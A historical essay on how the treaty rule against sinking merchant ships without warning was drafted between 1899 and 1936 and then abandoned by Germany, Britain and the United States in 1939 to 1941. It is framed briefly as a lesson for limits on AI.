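# Why agreed limits on weapons collapse in war, and what this means for AI restraint agreements

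## The submarine rule and how it was written, 1899 to 1936

On 6 November 1936, eleven governments, including the United States and Japan, signed a rule that no warship or submarine could sink a merchant ship without first bringing the people on board to a place of safety. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the American Chief of Naval Operations ordered the Pacific Fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare" (Mallison and Mallison, *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*). Unrestricted submarine warfare means sinking merchant ships without warning and without providing for the people on board, which the rule forbade.

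Some arms control agreements between states are development limits, which restrict what a state may build, stockpile or, in the case of AI systems, train, and which apply mainly before a war. The submarine rule was a use limit. It allowed navies to own submarines but restricted what captains could do with them once war had begun. Proposals to restrain AI now include limits of both kinds, and *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews the history of older weapons for signs of which might hold. It lists the submarine rule as a failure. The rule broke down between 1939 and 1941, but much of the trouble was already in the text, and its drafters knew about a good deal of it.

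### Prize rules, and a vessel that did not fit them

Under the older law of the sea, a warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning, but merchant ships came under the prize rules. A warship's captain had to order a merchant ship to stop and then examine its papers and cargo, a procedure called visit and search. If he found contraband, meaning goods that would help the enemy's war effort, he could seize the cargo or take the ship as a prize. In some circumstances he could sink the ship, but only after providing for the crew's safety. The law allowed attacks on an enemy's supplies but treated the sailors who carried them as noncombatants.

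A cruiser could do all this at little risk. It outgunned almost any merchant ship and had men to spare for a prize crew and space for prisoners. A submarine relied on concealment, but it had to surface to give a warning. On the surface it was so fragile that a merchant ship could hope to sink it by ramming or with a modest gun, which would have been suicidal to try against a cruiser. It also had no room for the crew of the ship it had stopped.

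Russia proposed a ban on submarines at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, before most governments owned any. Mallison's *Studies in the Law of Naval Warfare* describes the delegates' positions. Britain, which had the strongest surface fleet, and Germany, which was building a large one, would accept a ban if the other powers did. The Dutch delegate called the submarine "the weapon of the weak", and the French delegate thought it a defensive craft that no country should have to give up. Ten states voted for prohibition, all with reservations, nine voted against, and Russia itself abstained. The American Secretary of State, John Hay, had already warned his delegation that the dissent of one powerful nation could make such an agreement worthless. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, most of the major navies had submarines, and nobody proposed the ban again.

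### The First World War

German submarines kept to the prize rules for the first few months. Scharre and Lamberth write that in the few cases where the submarines attacked merchant ships, they fired a warning shot, searched for contraband and saw to the crew's safety before sinking anything.

British policy was part of the reason. Britain had begun arming merchant ships in 1913, and Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that the guns were "solely for defensive purposes" and that the ships would not fight warships. But the Admiralty instructed the ships' masters to open fire on any submarine that was plainly pursuing them with hostile intent, even if it had not yet done anything hostile, and to ram submarines on the surface. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, in effect a blockade of Germany. Germany responded in February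 1915 by declaring a "war zone" around the British Isles in which its submarines would sink merchant ships without warning. Lawyers later called such areas operational zones.

The United States, still neutral, proposed to Britain and Germany that neither use submarines against merchant ships except to enforce visit and search. The offer rested on reciprocity, with each side keeping the limit only if the other did. Germany agreed. Britain refused, arguing that the German zone already amounted to a claim to torpedo ships on sight and that submarines could not follow the old rules effectively.

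On 7 May 1915 the German submarine U-20 torpedoed the liner *Lusitania*. The Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025) puts the dead at 1,198, including 128 Americans. After American protests and another sinking, Germany ordered its captains in August not to sink passenger ships without warning. Periods of attack and restraint alternated through 1916. In January 1916 the American government wrote to all the belligerents that a gun on a merchant ship could serve only to make the ship stronger than a submarine, and so prevent the submarine from warning and searching it. Neither side changed its policy. In January 1917 Germany, hoping to break the stalemate on land, declared unrestricted submarine warfare against Britain, and in April the United States entered the war.

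The case of Captain Fryatt, which Mallison recounts, shows how this affected merchant sailors. Fryatt commanded an unarmed British steamer, the *Brussels*. When a German submarine called on him to surrender, he refused and tried to ram it. The Germans later captured him, denied him prisoner-of-war status and executed him as a *franc-tireur*, a civilian who takes up arms unlawfully. The British believed he had defended his ship, while the Germans held that a man who attacks a warship gives up a civilian's protection. The war did not settle whether a merchant ship with orders to fight still counted as a merchant ship, and the question was left to the diplomats who met afterwards.

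### Washington, 1921 to 1922

The peace treaties banned Germany and its allies from owning submarines. The victors kept theirs, and in December 1921, at the Washington Naval Conference, Britain proposed that everyone give them up. Lord Lee, First Lord of the Admiralty, told the delegates of the United States, Japan, France and Italy that submarines had sunk over 12 million tons of merchant shipping and killed 20,000 noncombatants, but had done almost nothing to stop the troop convoys. He offered to scrap Britain's fleet of about a hundred submarines if the others did the same.

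Lee insisted that Britain had no selfish motive, but he also let slip that it had kept some 3,000 surface craft in service to deal with nine or ten German boats at a time on the Atlantic approaches. The French admiral de Bon replied that the submarine was a cheap weapon for nations without a large navy and that it could do useful damage to trade even within the limits of honourable warfare. Italy and Japan also wanted to keep it, and the American chairman, Charles Evans Hughes, read out an advisory report that favoured keeping it. Each country's position followed fairly closely from the kind of fleet it had. The British admiral Richmond, whom Mallison quotes, later dismissed the argument over whether submarines were "offensive" or "defensive" as special pleading.

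Hughes then proposed a cap of 60,000 tons of submarines each for Britain and the United States, with the other powers staying at existing levels. This failed too, because France would not go below 90,000 tons. Even if the powers had agreed on abolition, they would have needed a way to verify each other's compliance. In the first winter of the war, American firms had secretly shipped submarines in sections to Canada for assembly, and Mallison takes this as a sign that a ban would have required international inspection.

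With both development limits gone, only a limit on use remained. Elihu Root, a former American Secretary of State, drafted resolutions that became a treaty on submarines and poison gas; the text is in the U.S. State Department's *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6* (1922). Article I restated the prize rules and held submarines to them in all circumstances. A submarine that could not capture a ship by the rules had to let the ship go. Article III made anyone who broke these rules, even on a superior's orders, liable to trial "as if for an act of piracy" before the courts of any power that caught him. In Article IV, the five powers recognised that submarines could not in practice be "commerce destroyers" without breaking the rules, and renounced that use of them among themselves.

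Articles I and IV contradict each other, as Root admitted. Article I tells a submarine how to stop and seize a merchant ship, while Article IV forbids it to do so at all. The U.S. Naval Institute's 1927 article *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences*, which reprints long stretches of the minutes, shows how this happened. Root meant Article I as a statement of existing law and Article IV as a change that the world might adopt in time. Arthur Balfour, for Britain, suggested that the five powers bind themselves to Article IV at once, and Root accepted immediately, without consulting the rest of his delegation.

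Root also conceded the main German defence. Germany had claimed during the war that a submarine could not follow the prize rules, and Root told the committee that "it was impossible". He concluded that submarine warfare on trade had to end. The 1927 article, written for naval officers, rejects the concession, arguing that a submarine could sometimes comply and that when it could not, the captain's duty was to leave the ship alone. Either doctrine would protect the crews if navies obeyed it. But the article's doctrine depends on a captain giving up one target after another in the middle of a war, a decision that Root's doctrine does not leave to him. Hughes himself called the exceptional cases in which a submarine could operate lawfully an "invitation and temptation" to break the law.

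Carlo Schanzer, who led the Italian delegation, asked for a definition of a merchant ship, and in particular whether a submarine might attack one that was regularly armed. Root declined, saying that no term in international law was better understood and that a definition would only "weaken and confuse it". He wanted a rule that the man in the street could understand, because he expected enforcement to depend largely on public opinion. Schanzer then stated for the record that Italy took the term to mean *unarmed* merchant vessels. The Japanese delegate, Hanihara, said that a merchant ship giving military assistance to the enemy was no longer a merchant ship. Two of the five signatories had therefore announced a narrower reading of the rule before anyone signed it.

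The same conference did agree on an exact definition of a "capital ship", beginning at 10,000 tons, in its treaty on naval limitation (official print, National Library of New Zealand). That treaty also let the powers strengthen the decks of merchant ships in peacetime so that they could carry guns in war.

The submarine treaty needed ratification by all five signatories, and France never ratified it, so the piracy clause and Article IV never took effect. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states might have done better to agree to use submarines only against warships. The five naval powers had signed something very close to that in Article IV.

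### Article 22

When the powers met again in London in 1930, the United States had come to support abolishing submarines. Lawrence Douglas, writing for the Naval Submarine League, attributes the change partly to strategy, because Japan had replaced Britain as the most likely enemy. Secretary of State Henry Stimson gave a different reason, saying that in any future war those who had submarines would be under "strong temptation, perhaps irresistible temptation" to use them in whatever way was most effective at the time. France and Japan again refused abolition. The conference limited the size of individual boats, and three of the five powers each accepted a ceiling of about 52,000 tons for their submarine fleets. All five signed a shorter version of the prize rules as Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty.

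The article begins by describing its contents as "established rules of International Law", so on paper the parties were creating nothing new. Its first rule is that submarines must obey the same law as surface vessels in their actions toward merchant ships. The rule makes no allowance for the submarine's thin hull or lack of space.

The second rule is the operative one. A warship, whether a surface ship or a submarine, may not sink or "render incapable of navigation" a merchant vessel without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. Because of the quoted phrase, a captain also may not cripple a ship and leave it to sink.

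The rule makes exceptions for "persistent refusal to stop on being duly summoned" and for "active resistance to visit or search". Both depend on how the merchant ship responds when a warship challenges it. A captain who torpedoes a ship from underwater without first challenging it can claim neither exception, because the ship's crew has not refused or resisted anything.

The last part of the rule is the test for a place of safety. The ship's own lifeboats do not count unless the people in them will be safe in the current sea and weather, either because land is close or because another vessel is there to take them aboard. A submarine alone in the middle of the Atlantic cannot meet this test, because it has no room for the merchant ship's crew, the lifeboats do not count, and no other ship is in sight. It must let the merchant ship go, even if she has stopped as ordered and is full of munitions.

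Article 22 has no piracy clause and no general ban on attacking trade. It also leaves "merchant vessel" undefined, eight years after Schanzer's question. It does not cover a ship that carries a gun, sails in convoy with warships, or radios a submarine's position to the nearest destroyer. One government could argue that a gun with standing orders to fire is active resistance, and another that resistance starts with the first shot. The article also does not specify what a navy may do if its enemy breaks the rule. The negotiators had considered that problem for tonnage. The clause just before Article 22, in the print at the National Library of New Zealand, lets a party exceed its allowance and the others then increase theirs in proportion.

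Most of the London treaty expired at the end of 1936, but the submarine rules were to remain in force "without limit of time". France and Italy had never ratified the treaty, so the rules did not formally bind them, according to a 1937 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. All the signatories therefore restated the rules word for word in a *procès-verbal* (a formal diplomatic record) of 6 November 1936, usually called the 1936 Protocol. They invited every other state to join, but the Protocol provided for no inspectors or penalties. Germany joined on 23 November, according to the list of parties in the UK Government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*. Britain had agreed in 1935 to drop the Versailles ban on German submarines, so Germany joined as a submarine power. The Soviet Union followed in February 1937. By July 1938, 37 countries had acceded besides the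 eleven original signatories, according to a minister's statement to the House of Commons in Hansard (1938).

### The Nyon patrols

Naval powers did enforce the submarine rule once, with some success, so Scharre and Lamberth are a little hard on the interwar declarations when they call them "effectively pointless". During the Spanish Civil War, unidentified submarines began sinking merchant ships in the Mediterranean that belonged to neither side. No government admitted to the attacks, but historians now attribute them to the Italian navy, which was helping Franco. On 14 September 1937 nine states, led by Britain and France and including the Soviet Union, signed an agreement at Nyon in Switzerland.

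The *Nyon Agreement, 1937* (lagen.nu, 1937) required the parties' warships to counter-attack and, if possible, destroy any submarine that attacked a non-Spanish merchant ship in breach of the 1930 rules. They were to do the same to a submarine found near a recent attack if the circumstances gave good grounds for believing it was responsible. The British and French fleets divided the patrol of most of the Mediterranean's high seas between them. The parties also agreed to keep their own submarines in port, except for exercises in marked areas and surface passages made with notice and a surface escort. This made patrolling much easier, because a submarine found submerged outside the exercise areas was unlikely to be friendly. Three days later, a further agreement extended the arrangement to attacks by surface ships and aircraft.

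Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, announced almost at once that "we believe we have stopped submarine piracy in the Mediterranean", as the Hokitika Guardian's *Piracy Patrol* (1937) reported, and the attacks did largely stop. Conditions were unusually favourable. The patrolling powers were at peace and had no wish to attack anyone's trade, and Italy, whose navy was behind the attacks, could hardly protest the sinking of a submarine it denied owning. Italy first refused to take part because it had not received parity with the other powers, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *Nyon Agreement* (1937). On 30 September it signed a supplementary agreement with Britain and France in Paris and joined the effort to prevent further attacks.

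## A rule that neither side could keep: the Atlantic, 1939 and 1940

A limit on a weapon is impracticable if a party can obey it only by giving up most of the weapon's military value. A submarine captain could always let a merchant ship go, but a navy whose captains let most ships go has little use for submarines against trade. A limit can also fail to define who or what it protects. Each party can then attack what it likes and still claim, perhaps sincerely, that it is complying. Better drafting can fix the second problem but not the first, because obeying an impracticable limit would still mean giving up most of the weapon's military value.

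The submarine rule had both faults, and the American naval officer Hyman Rickover connected them in an article in September 1935. According to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Joel Holwitt's history of American submarine policy, Rickover objected that the treaty gave armed and unarmed merchant ships the same immunity, so a submarine would have to surface and challenge ships that could sink it. He forecast that navies would ignore the treaty unless governments dealt with armed merchant ships. Governments restated the rule word for word a year later, and Britain and Germany went to war on 3 September 1939.

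### From prize rules to attack on sight

Much of the evidence with specific dates comes from the trial of Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines in 1939. The Allies tried him at Nuremberg with other German leaders in 1945 and 1946. His counsel, the naval judge Otto Kranzbühler, read British orders into the record to argue that Germany had only responded to British measures.

On paper, the British measures did come first. In 1938 the Admiralty issued a handbook on the defence of merchant shipping to the masters of British merchant ships. The "first and most important duty" of a master who sighted an enemy vessel was to report its type and position by radio. The report might save his ship, and might also give warships or aircraft a chance to destroy the attacker. The handbook had two rules on when armed ships could open fire. As long as the enemy respected international law, a master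 was to hold his fire until the enemy had made plain that he intended to capture the ship, and then to fire at once if only resistance could prevent it. If the enemy adopted a policy of sinking ships without warning, the master could fire on a submarine before it had attacked or demanded anything.

Even the milder of these rules fitted badly with the treaty. A submarine that surfaced and ordered a ship to stop was following Article 22, but the Admiralty told armed ships to fire on it if they could not otherwise escape. Although merchant ships had a traditional right to resist capture, active resistance was one of the two grounds on which a ship lost its protection.

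Mallison and Mallison record that Germany copied the 1936 rule into its prize code and gave the code to its submarine commanders. But on the first day of the war, the submarine *U-30* torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning. Dönitz testified that the submarine's captain had mistaken the liner in the dark for an auxiliary cruiser (a civilian ship converted for naval combat) and had broken explicit orders to spare passenger liners. He also admitted that the Germans had altered the submarine's log for political reasons. The Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, condensed from a report by three American naval officers who attended the trial, treats the *Athenia* as an exception and calls the German record in the early weeks "not a bad one". The officers also write that British merchant ships entered the war unarmed, although Dönitz recalled a report of one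 firing on a submarine as early as 6 September. On 9 September, the news agency Reuters prematurely reported that Germany was waging unrestricted submarine warfare.

Germany's first general departure from the rule came on 21 September, when it allowed its submarines to attack any ship, including a neutral one, that sailed without lights at night in the English Channel. The British army was then crossing to France in darkened transports. German submarines still had orders not to attack French ships, which they could not tell from British ones at night, and one had let a 20,000-ton troopship pass in front of its torpedo tubes.

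On 24 September the German command permitted immediate attack on ships that used their radios after a submarine had ordered them to stop. It soon extended this to ships that radioed on sighting a submarine. Also on 24 September, Britain announced that it would soon arm all its merchant ships. On 1 October the Admiralty said it had ordered them to ram German submarines if they could.

The German command responded on 4 October by allowing attacks without warning on armed enemy merchant ships. On 17 October it ordered submarines to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning, reasoning that any of them could be expected to resist. The rule had lasted a little over six weeks for ordinary British cargo ships. Passenger ships kept some protection for a few weeks more, but submarines could attack escorted passenger ships from 29 October and armed liners from 17 November.

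Neutral ships lost their protection more slowly. The United States had barred its own ships from a large area around Britain and the nearby European coast. On 24 November Germany warned the other neutral governments that their ships were no longer safe there. It cited the British guns and the ramming order, recommended that neutrals copy the American ban, and disclaimed responsibility for ships that ignored the advice. In January 1940 it began to allow attacks without warning in parts of the area. An order of 1 January covered Greek ships throughout the area and ships of every nationality in the Bristol Channel, and an order of 6 January covered part of the North Sea. By 18 January submarines could sink ships without warning anywhere near enemy coasts where Germany could pretend that they had hit a mine. The orders exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships. Captains were to fire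 only when nobody would see the torpedo's wake, and to falsify their logs so that Germany could show them to neutral governments that protested.

Britain gave a similar order in the spring of 1940, when Germany was invading Norway. British submarines in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark, were to attack German ships without warning by day and all ships at night. The government announced the policy on 8 May. On 13 June the Admiralty told its merchant captains that the more permissive of the handbook's two rules on gunfire now applied. On 17 August, after the fall of France, Germany declared the whole area around Britain an operational zone and removed most of the remaining restrictions on attacks there.

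### Whether the exceptions had come to cover every ship

The German case at Nuremberg can be set out as an argument in four steps:

1. Merchant ships have protection because the people on board are noncombatants.
2. Britain's defensive measures made its merchant ships part of the naval war.
3. A submarine could not safely find out which ships would resist.
4. The treaty's exceptions for refusal and resistance therefore covered nearly every ship, and the German orders did not break it.

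The dispute is over whether the treaty protects merchant ships because of what they are or because of how they behave. On the first reading, a ship keeps her protection until she refuses to stop or resists. On the second, a merchant ship that works for the navy may have no protection to begin with. Robert Tucker, writing for the US Naval War College, took the words "merchant vessel" to cover all merchant ships. Mallison and Mallison reject this reading, citing an April 1930 statement in which the lawyers who drafted Article 22 excluded any ship "participating in hostilities in such a manner as to cause her to lose" a merchant ship's immunities.

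That statement helps the German case less than the Mallisons suggest. It is circular, because it does not specify which kinds of participation make a ship lose her immunity. It also applies to a ship taking part "at the moment", which fits a ship firing on a submarine better than a whole merchant fleet with standing orders. The Mallisons add that lawyers should read a treaty so that it has some practical effect, and that Tucker's reading would leave this one with none. But they also hold that no neutral merchant ship in the German zones of the Atlantic was entitled to immunity. On their reading, the rule against sinking without warning protected almost no ships in the main theatre of the submarine war, although they insist that survivors kept an absolute right to protection.

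Some of the British measures made merchant ships part of the naval effort more clearly than others. Radio reports were the most plainly military. A report could bring an aircraft to attack a submarine within minutes, and Kranzbühler pointed out that even a hospital ship loses its immunity if it passes on military information. But any ship in danger will call for help, and it is hard to imagine a workable rule against that. Depth charges, which explode underwater, are useful only against a submerged submarine. Dönitz argued that this made them offensive weapons, since a submarine "is harmless under water". His argument is hard to accept because his submarines fired torpedoes while submerged.

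Lawyers and naval officers had disagreed about guns on merchant ships since the previous war. *Submarine and Place of Safety*, a 1941 comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, cites the American government's admission in 1916 that armed merchant ships placed submarines under restrictions that "did not seem just or reasonable". A 1932 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings* takes the merchant captain's side, arguing that a ship that fires while running away, to make the submarine dive and lose speed, is defending herself against a criminal. It also complains that the London treaty had made it lawful to torpedo a ship merely for fleeing.

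Both positions were reasonable, which is part of why the rule failed. Britain armed its merchant ships because submarines might sink them without warning, and Germany sank them without warning because they were armed. Each government could describe its own steps as defensive. Germany's argument seems right for a ship that had fired on a submarine or reported its position, but it is much weaker for a ship whose master had orders to do either but had not yet done so.

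The claim that a submarine could not tell which ships would resist grew stronger as the autumn went on. In early September most British ships had no guns, and a submarine captain who looked carefully could often see whether a ship was armed. But he could not see a radio operator or a master's instructions through a periscope, and after 1 October even an unarmed ship might try to ram him. Even careful identification sometimes failed. A German court-martial acquitted one commander, Kraemer, who had attacked a German ship running the British blockade after checking it again through the periscope.

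The order of 4 October offers a small test of Rickover's diagnosis. For thirteen days German submarines followed roughly the distinction that he had found missing from the treaty. They could attack armed enemy ships on sight but had to warn unarmed ones, unless those ships were unlit or used their radios. The distinction did not last, because Britain was arming all its ships and because unarmed ships could still ram submarines or report them by radio. This suggests that a definition based on guns alone would not have saved the rule. The test is a poor one, though, because the actual treaty gave Britain no reason to leave some ships unarmed, as a treaty that withdrew protection from armed ships would have done.

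Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Article 22 withdraws protection from a ship that has refused to stop or has resisted, but the order of 17 October withdrew it from every enemy ship because resistance was *to be expected*. A captain acting on that order did not need to give a ship the chance to comply, so nobody could learn whether it would have.

The argument is weaker still for neutral ships, which were not under the Admiralty's orders. Kranzbühler relied on a 1938 study by the German lawyer Ernst Schmitz, who held that a ship entering a forbidden zone was guilty of "persistent refusal to stop". On this view, a government can order every ship in a large part of the Atlantic to stop by publishing a notice. But Germany did not even announce the smaller zones of January 1940. It had issued only the general warning of November, and it tried to hide the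 cause of the sinkings.

The Mallisons offer a better defence, that neutral ships had in practice joined the British war effort. Britain could refuse port facilities throughout the Commonwealth to any ship without a British warrant, which drew neutral ships into its service. But Britain launched the warrant scheme in the summer of 1940, so it cannot justify sinkings in the Bristol Channel that January. Some neutral ships did sail in British convoys, and both sides at Nuremberg accepted that a ship under escort gave up its right to a warning, but that argument would cover only those ships.

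None of the premises affects the duty to people in the water either. Early in the war, Dönitz told his captains in Standing Order 154 not to pick up survivors or concern themselves with a ship's boats, and added that "weather conditions and the distance to land play no part". Article 22 required a captain to consider both, among other conditions, before counting lifeboats as a place of safety.

### What the dates can settle

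The prosecution at Nuremberg rejected the claim that British conduct had forced Germany to respond as it did. It argued that German submarines had begun unrestricted warfare against enemy and neutral ships on 3 September 1939, and that Germany had used the law and alleged British violations to disguise this. The tribunal did not accept all of this argument and declined to convict Dönitz over attacks on armed British merchant ships.

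German submarines sailed under orders to follow the prize code, and Germany lifted the restrictions in stages over almost a year, so the claim about the first day is wrong as a description of German orders. According to Kranzbühler, the British Foreign Office admitted, even in the report that the prosecution used, that German submarines had behaved correctly in the first weeks.

The claim is harder to dismiss as an account of German intentions. A naval staff memorandum of 22 September proposed that submarines sink unlit ships without warning, that commanders receive this order only by word of mouth, and that they write in the log that they had mistaken each target for an enemy cruiser. Dönitz and another admiral, Wagner, testified that these were a young staff officer's ideas and that nobody had adopted them. This may be true of September, but by January official orders did require false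 logs, with mines as the excuse. Dönitz said that no navy has to tell its enemy what weapons it is using. He conceded that his government may also have wanted to avoid complications with neutral countries, which suggests that it doubted its actions were lawful.

The dates rule out some of the justifications. If the order on unlit ships dates from 21 September, it cannot have been retaliation for the British announcements of 24 September and 1 October. Kranzbühler dated Dönitz's request for permission slightly later, to 26 September. But his explanation was the troop traffic in the Channel, an argument from military need that does not depend on any British violation.

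By Kranzbühler's account, the British handbook cannot have caused the German orders either. He told the court that the naval staff had based the orders on its own experience, without accurate knowledge of the British instructions. The handbook makes the reports of hostile merchant ships more believable, but it does not show what the German staff was thinking in October 1939.

The dates of the two October orders are at least compatible with the defence. Dönitz said that German measures always came about four weeks after the Germans recognised a new British tactic. The order of 4 October came exactly four weeks after the first report of gunfire from a merchant ship. The order of 17 October also followed the ramming announcement, but by only sixteen days, so the pattern was less regular than he claimed.

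British timing is disputed in the same way. The Admiralty formally activated its more permissive rule on gunfire eight months after Germany had ordered attacks on all enemy merchant ships, so Britain looks like the side that waited. Kranzbühler replied that British captains already knew what to do from the Reuters report and the ramming broadcast. Dönitz thought the two British rules had the same effect in practice, because a master who sighted a submarine would assume that its crew meant to capture him.

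Some of the dates are uncertain. Kranzbühler read out an Admiralty instruction, dated 14 September, that provided for depth charges on armed merchant ships capable of 12 knots. The American officers dated the decision to three days after the announcement of 24 September and gave the speed as 17 knots. The record is also lopsided, because the prosecution had almost the entire archive of the German navy while the defence had a selection of British documents. The tribunal refused to hear evidence that British submarines, too, had sailed before war was declared.

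The officers concluded that a claim of retaliation "depends on timing" and that the evidence on timing was far from clear. They compared the two navies to boxers who each expected the other to land the first foul blow and were ready to return it. Better dates would help, but they would not establish Germany's motive. The German command might have issued the order of 17 October when it did because it wanted to keep the rule and gave it up under pressure, or because it had wanted to be rid of the rule from the start and was waiting for an excuse. To know which, one would have to know how Germany would have treated British merchant ships that carried no guns and sent no reports, which Britain did not test.

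Rickover's forecast that navies would ignore the treaty holds whichever reading is right. On the prosecution's account, Germany wanted to escape an impracticable rule and used the undefined status of armed ships as a pretext. On the defence's account, the same gap left German captains facing protected ships that might sink them.

The Skagerrak order is good evidence that the rule was partly at fault, not only German conduct. Britain had twice asked the other naval powers to abolish submarines, and with the world's largest merchant fleet it had more to gain from the rule than anyone. Yet when British submarines had German supply ships within reach, Britain ordered them to attack without warning. Germany had been attacking British ships without warning for about six months, so Britain could have called the attacks on German ships a reprisal, but that would not explain why its submarines were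 also ordered to sink neutral ships at night.

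## A surprise attack and a decision already prepared: the Pacific, December 1941

The United States abandoned the submarine rule within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, whereas Germany had taken almost a year to dismantle it around Britain. The first Japanese bombs fell shortly before 8 a.m. Hawaiian time on 7 December 1941. About four and a half hours later, at 5:52 p.m. in Washington, Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan.

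In *Execute Against Japan* (2009), a history based on the navy's planning records, the American submarine officer Joel Holwitt disputed the view that the order was a response to the attack. The order does look like one, and StrategyPage, an American military website, describes that view as commonly accepted.

The United States might have dropped the rule in retaliation, because Japan had broken it. It might have dropped the rule out of necessity, believing that it could not defeat Japan while keeping it, whether or not Japan did. Or the navy might have decided in advance to drop the rule once war began. The last two explanations are compatible, since the navy could have made its plan because it thought dropping the rule would be necessary. But a plan that would have gone ahead without any Japanese violation cannot have been retaliation.

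### The year before the order

American planners had worked since 1906 on War Plan Orange, a plan for war with Japan. It relied on Japan's need to import oil, metals and food by sea. The fleet would cross the Pacific, defeat the Japanese navy and impose a blockade, which surface ships would enforce under the prize rules. Submarines would scout for the fleet and attack warships. The submarine force's doctrine of April 1939 allowed attacks on convoys and on enemy merchant ships that were clearly armed, but not on other merchant ships "unless unrestricted commerce destruction is directed as a last resort".

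In November 1940 Stark wrote a strategy memorandum, Plan Dog, that proposed defeating Germany first and fighting a limited war against Japan, mainly through economic blockade. The navy did not have enough surface ships to control the western Pacific, so only submarines could reach Japan's trade at the start of a war. They would have to stay hidden to survive there, so they could not follow the prize rules. The memorandum did not state this explicitly.

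War Plan Rainbow 3, issued in December 1940, allowed fleet commanders to declare "strategical areas" closed to merchant ships. The stated aims were to protect the ships and to stop them from reporting on American forces. According to the review in HistoryNet, commanders could capture ships that entered these areas but not sink them.

In January 1941 Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet in the Philippines, wrote to Stark that the possibilities for raids on Japanese shipping "would be great if our submarines were free to wage 'unrestricted' war", but that his submarines would follow the existing instructions unless he heard otherwise. Stark replied in February that the problem of sinking merchant ships without warning was "unlikely to arise", because all the shipping within Hart's reach would probably be under Japanese naval control.

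Like the German order of 17 October 1939, this relied on a prediction about a whole class of ships. Stark was partly right, since the Japanese military took over almost two-thirds of the merchant fleet for its own transport. The rest stayed in civilian use, and a submarine captain had no easy way to tell them apart.

The Naval War College reached a similar conclusion separately. In March 1941 its president, Admiral Edward Kalbfus, sent a memorandum recommending unrestricted submarine and air warfare against Japan in war zones instead of through a formal blockade. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised on policy, rejected the memorandum, but Stark kept it and it influenced him, according to Rear Admiral James Wisecup's review of Holwitt's book in the *Naval War College Review*. In May the navy issued new instructions on maritime warfare that repeated the operative rule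 of Article 22.

By September Stark and his chief war planner, Rear Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, had decided to authorise unrestricted warfare as soon as war broke out. The HistoryNet review stresses that they chose not to wait for a Japanese violation that would let them present the order as retaliation. In October Turner sent word to Hart through the submarine officer James Fife that the authorisation would come within a week of the start of hostilities. On 27 November Stark told Hart directly that if "formal war eventuates" his instructions would include authority for unrestricted submarine and aerial warfare.

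Stark sent both Pacific commands a separate, better-known message the same day. In that message, whose text is in *The War Warning of November 27th*, he predicted a Japanese move within days, probably against the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or Borneo, and did not mention Pearl Harbor.

### What the attack changed

The evidence that the order was retaliation is poor. A Japanese submarine did sink an unarmed American merchant ship, the *Cynthia Olson*, within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Holwitt thinks the sinking would have justified a reprisal, but that the officers in Washington probably did not know about it when they issued the order. The raid on Pearl Harbor, whatever else it violated, did not break any rule about merchant ships. Stark's November message had also made Hart's authority conditional on war itself, so he would have received it even if Japan had attacked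 only the Philippines.

Retaliation is also supposed to give the other side a reason to behave better. But the American plan was secret and did not depend on how Japanese submarines treated merchant ships, so Japan could not have protected its own merchant ships by obeying the rule.

The evidence is much stronger for a prepared plan, and the reason for it was necessity. Holwitt writes that the decision "was not made on a whim or in reprisal". Starrett's *Whatever Sinks Your Boat*, a review that quotes the book at length, reports that the navy did consider how it might justify the policy. The possible grounds were Japanese atrocities in China and Japan's shared guilt, as Germany's ally, for German submarine warfare. The officers were looking to justify something they already wanted to do for other reasons.

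After the war the navy defended the policy as necessary. In a statement to reporters in February 1946, which the Evening Star printed under the headline *Unrestricted Warfare*, Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, argued that keeping to the treaty would have lengthened the war and increased casualties. He dated the policy to "a few days" after Pearl Harbor, which made it look more like a reaction than it was. Stark gave the order on the day of the attack, as Admiral Chester Nimitz later confirmed in evidence at Nuremberg.

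To assess whether abandoning the rule was necessary, Holwitt imagines the campaign under the 1939 doctrine. American submarines could have attacked convoys and armed ships, but Japan did not organise regular convoys until March 1944. Most of its merchant ships travelled alone, and the doctrine put unarmed ships sailing alone off limits. Japan might have noticed this and exploited it. Holwitt concludes that the United States would have abandoned the rule sooner or later, even if it had not done so on the first day. His conclusion is counterfactual, but it fits what Britain did off Norway in 1940.

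Jason Morgan's review in *Japan Review* goes further, calling unrestricted submarine warfare the linchpin of War Plan Orange and Pearl Harbor the result of decades in which both countries had planned for total war. The planning records do not support the first claim. The plan called for a surface blockade, and submarines took over the attack on trade only when the navy found in 1940 that it had too few ships. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Recapturing the Interwar Navy's Strategic Magic* lists unrestricted submarine warfare among the few major departures from the plan.

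Pearl Harbor did make the order much easier to accept. Barney Sieglaff, the duty officer on the submarine *Tautog* that day, asked afterwards, "who could have moral qualms about killing Japanese?" Holwitt argues that two years of German sinkings in the Atlantic had also made an American campaign seem permissible, even though President Roosevelt had condemned them. The breakdown of the rule between Britain and Germany had weakened it for the United States before the country was at war with either Germany or Japan.

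### Who authorised the order

Holwitt found no document showing that Stark or Turner discussed the order with Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, or with Roosevelt. He believes this was deliberate, and Navy Reads (2016) quotes him as writing that the officers kept the decision "out of the hands of civilian policy makers". According to Wisecup, Stark knew the State Department would never agree, so he chose not to raise the matter before the country was at war. A few months earlier, Roosevelt had told the public that all freedom "depends on freedom of the seas".

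The historian Richard Frank, who wrote the HistoryNet review, accepts that the documents are missing but doubts that this settles the matter. Roosevelt received a great deal of information about even minor naval business, and he liked to leave no record of sensitive decisions. He had also received Plan Dog and agreed with its general principles, so he knew that the navy meant to strangle Japan's economy and may have worked out what that required of the submarines.

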